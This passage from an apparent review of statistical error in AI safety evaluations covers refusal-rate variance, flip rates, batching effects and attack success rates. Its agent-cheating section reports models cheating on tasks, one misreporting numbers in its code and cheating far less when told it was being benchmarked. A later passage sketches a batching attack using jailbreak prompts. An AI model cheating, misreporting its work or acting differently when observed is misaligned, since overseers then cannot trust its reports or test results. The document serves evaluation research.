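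The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from a larger population. Safety prompts often aren't, because people write them in groups of similar prompts. If the 200 prompts were 20 templates with ten near-copies each, and all the copies of a template had the same *p*, the prompt variance would be divided by 20 instead of 200. The standard error with one answer each would then be 9.2 points instead of 3.5. Wang did not apply the statistical correction for this kind of clustering. No correction can extend results from English requests to requests in another language.

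### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Prompt variance matters much less when the question is which of two models is safer. If both models get the same prompts, an unusually hard set raises both failure rates, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. This is a paired comparison. For models A and B, the variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p_A - p_B] + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_A(1-p_A)] + \mathrm{E}[p_B(1-p_B)]}{K}\right)$$

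The prompt term now depends only on how the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt.

Let model A be the one from the earlier example, and let model B have a *p* of 0.05 where A has 0.1, and 0.85 where A has 0.9. B is 5 points safer on every prompt, so the gap doesn't vary and the prompt term is zero.

| Standard error of the 5-point difference | 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
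| Different prompts for each model | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Same 200 prompts, paired | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Only the last cell meets this threshold. Repeated answers help little without pairing, because the prompt variance remains, but they help a lot when the comparison is paired.

Wang calculated similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer each can detect a difference of 11 points. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

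Wang then measured the variances across more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. In paired comparisons, the sampling variance was usually larger than the prompt variance, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers to each question from each model, the prompt part of the standard error was typically less than half the sampling part. On SWE-bench Verified, in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), the prompt part was about a sixth of the sampling part. The difference between those two runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

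In the 200-prompt example, the prompts contributed more error than the sampling, but that example concerned a single model's score. Models with similar overall ability tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing their results in a comparison removes most of the prompt variance and leaves the sampling variance of both models.

Wang also found that the paired standard error with one answer per question is usually close to the standard error of one model's score:

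$$\mathrm{SE}[A-B] \approx \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

To see why, suppose two models have the same *p* on every question, and *p* follows the U-shaped Beta(*m*, 1 − *m*) distribution across questions, so each model solves most questions either nearly always or nearly never. The prompt term then cancels, and the two models' sampling variances add up to exactly *m*(1 − *m*). By this rule, if two models each fail about 10% of 400 prompts, their paired standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be chance.

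All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and safety tests may behave differently. Two models can tend to fail the same maths problems even when their developers disagree about which requests to refuse. In the extreme case, model B tends to comply with exactly the prompts that model A tends to refuse, so *p* is 0.9 for one model wherever it is 0.1 for the other. The paired standard error is then 6.4 points, more than the 5.0 points for separate sets of prompts. An evaluator can check whether two models tend to refuse the same prompts from the labels for each prompt, but not from two published percentages.

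A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With enough answers, a paired test can distinguish a model that fails 1.0% of the time on every prompt from one that fails 1.1% of the time.

### Errors that every answer shares

Two more sources of error affect all the answers at once: the training run that produced the model, and the judge. If their effects are independent of each other and of the rest, the formula becomes

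$$\mathrm{Var}[\text{score}] = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p] + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term is the variance in the average failure rate from retraining the model with a new seed. The second is the variance from using a different, equally reasonable judge. Neither is divided by *n* or *K*, because every answer comes from the same saved weights and goes to the same judge.

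If the training term has a standard deviation of 3 points and the judge term 2 points, the standard error in the 200-prompt example would be 5.0 points with one answer per prompt and 4.6 with ten. Even with unlimited prompts and answers, it would be 3.6 points. Only more training runs can reduce the training term, and only more judges, or a check against trusted labels, can reduce the judge term.

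If the judge samples a fresh verdict for each answer, its random inconsistency is part of the sampling variance and shrinks as *K* grows. This is because *p* becomes the chance that the model produces an answer and the judge labels it harmful.

The training term belongs in the formula only when the claim is about a training method, not about one released model.

Wang shows that the usual statistics can miss the variance that comes from the training seed. They estimate sampling variance from individual questions and assume that randomness affects each question separately, but a training seed affects many questions together. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If prompts and sampling accounted for all the variation, about 5% of pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. More pairs than that did so on a test called NQ, and fewer did on another,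 HellaSwag.

Retraining a large model just to measure this term is rarely affordable. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a cheaper indicator, the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. They compared it with the variation between 20 models of a billion parameters each, ten trained with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy by one measure were usually noisy by the other, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order (an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). This suggests that checkpoints can show which tests are sensitive to the training seed. But the benchmarks measured knowledge, maths and coding, so the relationship may not hold for refusals after fine-tuning.

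### A current example: how often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the benchmark covered 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

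According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8, so at least some scenarios must have several variants.

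The exact number of runs in which the agent cheats matters less than how many scenarios those runs come from. Suppose the score is about 4%, from 125 runs across 25 scenarios. If the agent cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, the standard error is about 1.8 points, all of it from sampling, and more runs would reduce it. If the agent always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, a rerun would give exactly the same score, but the standard error for 25 new scenarios would be 3.9 points, regardless of the number of runs.

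Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a standard 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, roughly what 140 independent runs would give. If Gray Swan ran many more than that, the interval probably already includes some of the variation between scenarios.

The largest differences on the tracker hold however the error is divided among its sources. With 25 independent scenarios, the standard error of a score *m* can't exceed the square root of *m*(1 − *m*)/25. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Faisal lists at 62.8%, that limit is 9.7 points, and its gap to GPT-6.2 Astra is 62 points. The order of the top two is harder to establish. If every run were independent and had the same chance of cheating, it would take about 8,000 runs per model to establish a difference between 0.8% and 1.1%. All the models face the same scenarios, so a paired analysis could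 need fewer runs.

Using a different set of scenarios can change the results much more than these intervals suggest. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Gray Swan's figure for both models is 4.1%. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments, so its average on a new benchmark would depend heavily on whether it included similar environments.

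The judge could also have changed that result. When peralice first skimmed the runs marked as cheating, the automatic graders seemed to be making mistakes, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Prompt wording also affected the cheating rate. In one environment built to tempt the model, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line calling it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Peralice describes this as tentative work done in a couple of days. If a benchmark used such a line in every prompt, the line would affect every run, and repeating the runs would only measure the lower rate more precisely.

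## Do refusal rates survive resampling?

Rerunning a test of several hundred harmful requests usually changes the refusal rate by only one or two percentage points, but many individual requests get a different label. Larsen's data support both claims, though the paper emphasises the changed labels and concludes that single-shot evaluation, which collects one answer per prompt, is unreliable.

### Flip rates and the stability index

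Larsen's 20 answers per prompt came from five seeds at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. One odd label among the 20 is enough for a flip, so Larsen also defines a Safety Stability Index, the share of a prompt's answers that have its most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of answers with label *c*, and *N* is the total number of answers. One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full compliances, so its index is 10/20, or 0.5. A prompt whose answers all have the same label has an index of 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which for 20 answers means that at least five have a label other than the most common one.

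| Model | Flipped in all 20 runs | Unstable | Flipped in 5 runs at 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Average | 24.9% | 10.2% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% |

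Llama's flip rate more than quadruples between temperature 0 and 1.0, but Qwen 3's hardly changes above 0.3. The average index falls much less than the flip rates rise, from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at 1.0. Even at the highest temperature, a prompt still gets its most common label about 94% of the time on average.

Flip rates also depend on how many times the evaluator asks. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *r* and complies otherwise, the chance of seeing both outcomes in *K* independent runs is

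$$1 - r^K - (1-r)^K$$

A prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping in five runs, a 64% chance in 20, and a chance above 99% in 100, even though the model is equally safe in all three cases. Larsen's headline flip rate of 18% to 28% is for 20 runs, so it isn't comparable to a flip rate from a study that used five. Those 20 runs also mix four temperatures, so some of the flips come from changing the temperature rather than from repeating the same test.

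### What the greedy runs reveal

The five runs at temperature zero were plain repeats, and Larsen compared their texts for two of the models. All five answers matched exactly for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen ran the models in vLLM with batches of 32 and no determinism settings, so rounding probably caused the differences.

The labels changed far less often than the wording. Qwen's text varied on 82.4% of prompts and its label on 9.2%, while Llama's text varied on 26.6% and its label on 5.1%. This makes sense because a model can word a refusal in many ways, and changing a phrase rarely turns it into compliance.

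A few of the flips occurred because the judge labelled identical texts differently. Excluding those leaves about 44 flips among the 233 Llama prompts whose text varied, and 72 among the 722 such Qwen prompts. Llama's wording changed much less often than Qwen's, but when it did, the label was about twice as likely to change. An evaluator who only checks whether the texts match would misjudge which model has the more repeatable labels, or at least how large the difference is.

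The 7.8% flip rate at temperature zero shows that serving and judging can produce flips without any random choice of tokens, but we can't use it to work out how many flips each cause produces at higher temperatures. The rate at temperature 1.0 is 19.4%, and the 11.6-point difference can't simply be attributed to random sampling. A prompt counts as flipped only once, however many causes there are, and many of the prompts that flip because of rounding would probably also flip because of sampling.

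### Which requests flip

Larsen sorted the requests into 12 kinds of harm by matching keywords. Four of them show how much the subject matters:

| Kind of request | Number of requests | Average index | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

Copyright requests also had the highest rate of full compliance, at 45.9%. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

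The exact percentages need some caution because the first three rows imply about 132 unstable prompts, more than Larsen's total for any model (about 125 at most). Perhaps some prompts matched the keywords for two categories. Even so, copyright requests clearly account for most of the instability, and a flip on a request for song lyrics is much less worrying than one on a request for help with a weapon.

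The wording of a request had only weak effects on stability. Requests with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable, and those with several sentences were slightly less so. Larsen presents both results as exploratory.

Within each model, prompts with more compliance were also less stable, which Larsen interprets as the model responding inconsistently to borderline requests. Part of this correlation is built into the measure. These models refuse most requests, so a prompt with no compliance can easily have a perfect index, but a few compliant answers usually come mixed with refusals, which rules out a perfect index.

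Many benchmarks use only two labels, safe and unsafe, so a change between two answers with the same label doesn't count as a flip. Larsen recalculated the average flip rate over 20 runs using two labels. It fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. More than half of the original flips therefore didn't involve a switch between full compliance and a partial answer or a refusal.

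### How many answers does a prompt need?

Larsen drew small samples from Llama 3.1 8B's answers and checked how often a sample's majority label matched that of the full set. The full set was five answers at a fixed temperature, or all 20 when the temperatures were pooled.

| Answers drawn | At 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
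| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

To reach more than 97% agreement, Larsen recommends collecting one answer at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling.

The recommendation for high temperatures is the weakest. Five answers always agree perfectly with a reference made of the same five answers, as Larsen acknowledges, so the table can't show whether five are enough at temperature 1.0. The reference is also unreliable for the prompts that matter most here. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, there is no correct majority label, but a single answer will still match the majority of five about 69% of the time because it is one of the five.

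The first row of the table repeats the stability index. Larsen defines the index as the share of answers with the majority label, which is also the chance that one randomly chosen answer has that label. So the finding that single-shot evaluation "misclassifies" about 7.5% of prompts is the same measure of how much the labels vary, not separate evidence that the tests give wrong results.

A majority vote may also be the wrong target for a safety test. If a model gives harmful help in 30% of its answers to a prompt, the majority label is a refusal, and collecting more answers only makes that label more certain. The share of harmful answers is more informative. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, and calculates that half of these would need two attempts or fewer, on average, to produce one. The estimated number of attempts is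 probably somewhat low, because Larsen used the same answers to select the combinations and to calculate their compliance rates. The finding still matters for any product that lets users regenerate an answer.

### One prompt or the whole benchmark

Larsen argues that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is true of conclusions about a single prompt. If one evaluator sends a request once, gets a refusal and reports that the model refuses it, a second evaluator who sends the same request may well see the model comply.

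A benchmark average is much more stable, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose that a model refuses 76 of the 876 prompts half the time and never varies on the other 800. Each of the 76 has a sampling variance of 0.25, so the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{76 \times 0.25}}{876} \approx 0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points. Yet each of the 76 prompts has a 94% chance of flipping within five runs. A study with five seeds would find that about 71 prompts flipped, or 8.1% of the benchmark, which is close to Larsen's average at temperature zero. That flip rate sounds alarming next to an error of half a point, but both figures describe the same model.

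Larsen's own results allow a similar calculation at temperature 1.0. With five answers per prompt, the standard estimate of a prompt's sampling variance is at most 1 minus its index. For example, four refusals and one compliance give a variance of 0.2 and an index of 0.8, while three refusals and two compliances give a variance of 0.3 and an index of 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average index at this temperature, 0.926, so its average sampling variance was at most 0.074. A refusal rate based on one answer to each of the 876 prompts would therefore have a standard error of at most 0.9 points (the square root of 0.074/876), even though nearly a quarter of Llama's prompts flipped.

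For comparison, choosing 876 different prompts of the same kind would give an error of about 1.4 points, if the prompts were independent and the refusal rate was Llama's overall 79.3%. Collecting five answers to each prompt would cut the 0.9-point error to 0.4 points, but would not reduce the error from the choice of prompts.

A single run is good enough for some comparisons and too noisy for others. Over the whole study, Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78.5%, so one run would very likely show Qwen refusing more often. But Llama's rate was only 0.8 points above Gemma's. At temperature 1.0, the sampling error of that difference could be as large as 1.1 points with one answer per prompt from each model, so a single run could easily put the two in the wrong order.

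Scores for individual harm categories are also less stable than the overall score, because they come from fewer prompts and some categories contain most of the unstable prompts. With one answer per request, the score for Larsen's 112 copyright requests could have a standard error of up to 4.7 points. With only 15 self-harm requests, one flip moves that category's score by 6.7 points, although those requests rarely flipped.

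Larsen's flip rates may not apply to today's leading models. All four models tested are small, and Larsen notes that larger ones could behave differently. The requests also contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). A successful jailbreak may leave a model closer to the line between refusing and complying, where flips are more common.

The argument about averages doesn't depend on those details. Even if a model refused each of 876 prompts half the time, with one independent answer per prompt, the standard error of its refusal rate would be 1.7 percentage points. With 100 such prompts, it would be 5 points, so small benchmarks need repeated answers much more than large ones do.

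Changing the temperature, however, can shift the results for many prompts in the same direction, which also shifts the average. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, and suggests that the answers at that temperature may simply have been less coherent.

### What AI companies report

Companies publish most of their refusal rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Two cards from September 2026 give some idea of how sampling error enters these reports, though cards for newer models have since followed both.

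Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its main measure is the harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the answer did not facilitate the harm. The rate counts safe redirections as well as refusals.

| Claude model | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
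|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the API, with no system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 97.09% (± 0.20) |
| On claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | Not available |

The API is the interface for software developers, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

The section with these results doesn't give the temperature or the number of answers per prompt, and it doesn't define the ± figures. For its methods, it mostly refers readers to the earlier card for Claude Opus 5. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 is 1.67 points below Opus 5, and the strength of that result depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are 95% margins, the gap is more than four standard errors. If they are standard errors, it is only 2.2, which is still significant by the usual convention but much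 less convincing.

Fable 5.1's margin is also more than four times as wide as Opus 5's. Its higher failure rate explains only a factor of about 1.2. If a difference in the number of independent answers explained the rest, Opus 5 would have needed about 15 times as many as Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have run the two tests differently or calculated the margins differently. Readers can't tell which without the number of prompts and answers.

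The API results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a rough check on resampling in a leading model. Anthropic releases this class of model in two forms with different safeguards, and ran these tests without the extra safeguards, so the two figures are close to a repeat of the same test. They differ by 0.15 points. This is only one pair of results, but it fits the expectation that resampling hardly changes a large benchmark's average.

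Adding the claude.ai system prompt had a far larger effect than any of the margins, cutting Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about 11. The scoring rule probably matters too. Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's deficit against Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Larsen's judge might have labeled such an answer partial, while Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many of them.

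For longer conversations, Anthropic does state how often it repeats some tests. A new suite on influence operations runs each of its 16 scenarios ten times, with another Claude model playing the user. Random draws by both models make the conversations vary. But the 160 conversations cover only 16 scenarios, so they provide less evidence about new scenarios than 160 unrelated conversations would.

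Some of the card's scores have no margin of error, including Fable 5.1's 0% rate of refusing harmless requests through the API. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every answer has the same label, but the true rate may be higher than 0%. For example, zero refusals in 1,000 independent answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which is the share of cases where the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. The card warns that its evaluations "are subject to some variation" but doesn't say in that passage how much of the variation comes from sampling. It also doesn't give a temperature or the number of answers per prompt. It gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

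OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. If those failures were partly random, choosing prompts this way can bias later comparisons. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 200 prompts, and the developer keeps the 100 or so on which it failed in one run. On the next run, the unchanged model will give safe answers to about half of those. Comparing a new model's score with the old failures would therefore overstate its improvement. Scoring both models on new runs, separate from those used to choose the prompts, avoids most of this problem.

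## Does a refusal depend on what else the server is processing?

A refusal can depend on what else the server is processing, but it rarely does. The number of requests in a batch changes how a model's calculations round, which can turn a borderline refusal into compliance, or the reverse. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often this happens in four studies, labelled A to D. All four use greedy decoding, so random token choice plays no part. Study A suggested that batching disturbs safety behaviour more than other abilities, but the later studies supported only a much narrower claim.

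Server batching keeps each request's text separate. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies batch prompting instead, which puts several questions into a single prompt and so changes the input.

### Why a safety test needs ordinary questions

Study A used three open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each model answered each prompt alone and again in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A flip means that the same prompt got one label alone and a different one in a batch.

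The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for social stereotypes. Kadadekar also ran multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to measure capability. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%.

The 0.51% would be hard to interpret without the capability questions. *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a longer account of Study A, reports that batching changed the wording of roughly 6% to 10% of answers. When that much text changes, a few labels of any kind will change too. The capability questions measure this background instability on the same models and server. If their labels had flipped as often as the safety labels, the results would give no sign that refusals are especially fragile.

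The control is imperfect because a refusal label depends on the wording of an answer up to 256 tokens long, so it has more chances to change than a multiple-choice label, which depends on a single letter. Some of the gap may therefore come from the format of the questions.

The automatic scoring was a bigger problem because it searched for set phrases and could count a reworded refusal as compliance. *Technical Report 138 v2* traces five apparent flips to a single prompt, where the scorer did not recognise a curly apostrophe. One person later reviewed 63 candidate flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Kadadekar estimates that this lowers the safety flip rate to about 0.16%, almost the same as the capability rate.

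That estimate is rough because no second reviewer checked the labels, and because reviewing them could remove false flips but couldn't recover real ones that the scorer had missed.

A repeat with 187 borderline prompts per model found higher flip rates, 1.68% for safety and 0.42% for capability. This doesn't independently confirm the gap, because some of the prompts were chosen because they had flipped in the first test, and the repeat still relied on automatic scoring.

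Kadadekar also checked whether the flips came from real batches. The main test sent requests at the same moment, which doesn't guarantee that the server processes them together. A second method sent a list of prompts in a single call. With this method, safety labels flipped 0.80% of the time, and the two methods agreed 99.4% of the time on whether a label flipped. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two methods that flipped labels independently at these rates would agree about 98.7% of the time.

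### Fifteen models instead of three

Study B repeated the comparison on 15 models with between 360 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026), from the research project behind the four studies, breaks down the results:

| Models | Safety labels that flipped | Capability labels that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Study A, 3 models | 0.51% | 0.14% |
| Study B, first 7 models | 0.63% | 0.47% |
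| Study B, 8 more models | 0.85% | 1.09% |
| Study B, all 15 models | 0.75% | 0.80% |

Across all 15 models, the ratio of safety flips to capability flips was 0.94, so the large gap in Study A was not a general pattern.

Even the small excess of safety flips in the first seven models depends on what counts as a safety question. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, made up only 50 of each model's 468 safety prompts, but its labels flipped 2.7% of the time, accounting for nearly half of all the safety flips. Without it, the safety flip rate would be about 0.4%, slightly below the capability rate. Banterhearts counts TruthfulQA as a safety test, while the appendix to Kadadekar's paper lists it under capability.

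Flip rates varied far more between models than between safety and capability comparisons. Microsoft's Phi-2 flipped on 2.39% of safety comparisons, and TinyLlama 1.1B on none. An analysis with at least three models per safety training method found no significant link between the method and the flip rate (p = 0.942). An earlier analysis of seven models had seemed to show a link (p = 0.008), but three of its four methods had only one model each.

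How often a model's text changed at all was a much better predictor of its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.909 across the 15 models. Batching changed 42.9% of Phi-2's answers but only 2.1% of those from one version of OLMo 2 1B, which had a safety flip rate of 0.17%. Part of this correlation is automatic, since a fixed scoring rule can't give a different label unless the text changes. The correlation is still useful because an evaluator can compare texts without a judge and look more closely at models whose answers change a lot.

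In the first seven models, larger batches did not consistently raise the safety flip rate, which was 0.58% at batch sizes of 2, 8, 16 and 32, and 0.85% at 4.

### Do the other prompts matter?

Someone could try to exploit batching by flooding a shared server with jailbreak prompts, in the hope of weakening its refusals to other customers. Study C tested this with the same three models as Study A. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 143* (2026) describes the set-up. Each of 468 safety prompts went to the server alone, and then with seven other requests of various kinds. With three models, that makes 1,404 comparisons for each kind of neighbour:

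| The seven other requests | Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal | Average change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 1 | −0.50 points |
| Jailbreaks | 9 | 1 | −0.64 points |
| Four harmless, three jailbreaks | 11 | 1 | −0.78 points |
| Requests that models tend to refuse | 8 | 3 | −0.43 points |

The content of the neighbouring requests made almost no difference. When Banterhearts compared jailbreak neighbours with harmless ones, only seven labels differed, four towards compliance and three towards refusal. The rounding explanation predicts this, since only batch size should matter. But none of the three models uses a mixture of experts, so the study can't rule out an effect in models where tokens from different requests compete for space in the same experts.

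Kadadekar reports no aggregate effect "at 4.7pp sensitivity". This means that a true change of 4.7 percentage points would have had an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The figure matches the standard formula for comparing two separate groups of *n* prompts with an average refusal rate of *m*:

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2m(1-m)}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.737 \times 0.263}{1404}} \approx 0.047$$

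By this standard, the study would usually miss a drop in the refusal rate from 74% to 72%. On a service that receives a million harmful requests, such a drop would mean 20,000 more harmful answers.

But the formula ignores the pairing, which makes the study more sensitive than 4.7 points suggests. Banterhearts' paired intervals for the average change all lie below zero. Judging by their widths, they appear to be 90% intervals rather than the usual, stricter 95%. They therefore provide only modest evidence that refusals drop slightly when a prompt shares a batch, whatever the other requests contain.

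The greater uncertainty is whether the batches formed as intended. Banterhearts could verify this for only 22.1% of the observations it checked. In the rest, the server may have run the prompt alone or with only some of the prompts meant to share its batch. If the effect existed only in the verified cases, averaging over all cases would shrink it by a factor of about 4.5, and a test with a sensitivity of 4.7 points could miss a true effect of up to 21 points. The paired intervals allow a tighter limit because they extend no lower than −1.2 points, which would correspond to a drop of about 5 points in the same worst case.

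Kadadekar also points out that 28 of 31 flips went towards compliance, which sounds more worrying than the averages. That count leaves out the last row of the table, which brings the total to 36 of 42. Banterhearts' comparisons between conditions also imply that the 31 flips involve at most 19 different combinations of prompt and model, so some prompts are counted more than once. Banterhearts added the test of direction after seeing the data, and nobody reviewed these flips by hand.

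Some imbalance is also expected, because the models refused about 74% of the prompts when each ran alone. If every answer were equally likely to flip, about 74% of flips would go towards compliance. In Study B, however, 159 flips went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. Flips in Studies A and C leaned towards compliance, but those two studies share their models and many of their prompts, so they are not independent evidence of a general direction.

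### What happens when only the kernels change

The first three studies show that some labels change when a prompt joins a batch, but they don't isolate the reason. Study D isolates it by changing only the kernels.

Kadadekar used an H100, a data-centre GPU, to rerun 55 cases from Study A in which the label had flipped. Each prompt ran alone and in a batch, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then with its batch-invariant ones. The models, prompts, batches and hardware were the same for both sets of kernels.

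| Kernels | Labels that differed between alone and batched | Texts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

All 22 prompts that flipped under only one type of kernel flipped under the standard kernels. If the kernels made no difference, each of these prompts would be equally likely to flip under either type, and the probability of a split this lopsided in either direction would be about 1 in 2 million. Scoring errors can't explain the result either, because the texts were identical under the batch-invariant kernels.

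The 40% flip rate under standard kernels is not an estimate of how often refusals flip in general, because the test included only cases that had already flipped once. But this selection doesn't undermine the causal conclusion, since both types of kernel were tested on the same 55 cases.

Only four of the 22 flips were on jailbreak prompts, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026). Ten were on questions about stereotypes and eight were on TruthfulQA. Rounding works the same way whatever the topic, so all 22 are evidence about the cause. But the direct evidence that standard kernels can flip a refusal comes from those four prompts, and nobody checked their labels by hand in this run.

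The result also applies to only one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. Even there, no flips in 55 cases is compatible with a true flip rate of up to 6.5% among similar cases. Kadadekar advises testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that the finished product will use.

### Larger models

There appears to be no independent replication on larger models. The closest is Banterhearts' own extension of Study B to three models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters, which are not among the 15. Safety labels flipped in 0.34% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.24%. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the safety flip rate fell steadily with size:

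| Qwen 2.5 model | Safety labels that flipped |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.98% |
| 3B | 0.68% |
| 7B | 0.47% |
| 14B | 0.30% |

This suggests that larger models are more stable, but the rates for the smallest and largest models correspond to only about 23 and 7 flips. The project also lost the raw data for the larger models when a cloud session disconnected, so nobody can rescore those answers.

Larsen's study also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, and 9.2% of prompts flipped across five greedy runs, compared with 0.47% in Banterhearts' single comparison. The extra runs explain only part of the difference. If one label in five is different, 40% of the possible pairs of runs disagree, so two of Larsen's runs would disagree on at least 3.7% of prompts on average, which is still about eight times Banterhearts' figure. Larsen also used different prompts, three labels instead of two, and a language model as judge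 instead of fixed rules.

All four studies come from one author, and none of them covers a leading commercial model or a model spread over several GPUs.

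## What does an attack success rate measure when each attempt is a random draw?

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works within a certain number of attempts, so readers need that number to interpret the rate. The same attack on the same model can score 1% when each harmful request gets one attempt and 98% when each gets a few hundred. Papers report both single-attempt and many-attempt rates, often under the same name. Many of these rates also depend on a random search for a working prompt, which the researchers may have run only once.

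### One attempt or the best of many

Suppose an attack on a particular request succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. A one-shot success rate counts a single response per request, so this request contributes *p* on average. A best-of-*K* rate counts the request as a success if at least one of *K* responses succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

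$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is about 0.98.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose a stricter count, in which a request is a success only if all *K* verdicts on it are harmful. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of that is *p*<sup>*K*</sup>. The three counts are far apart even for *K* = 10:

| One-shot | Best of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|
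| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
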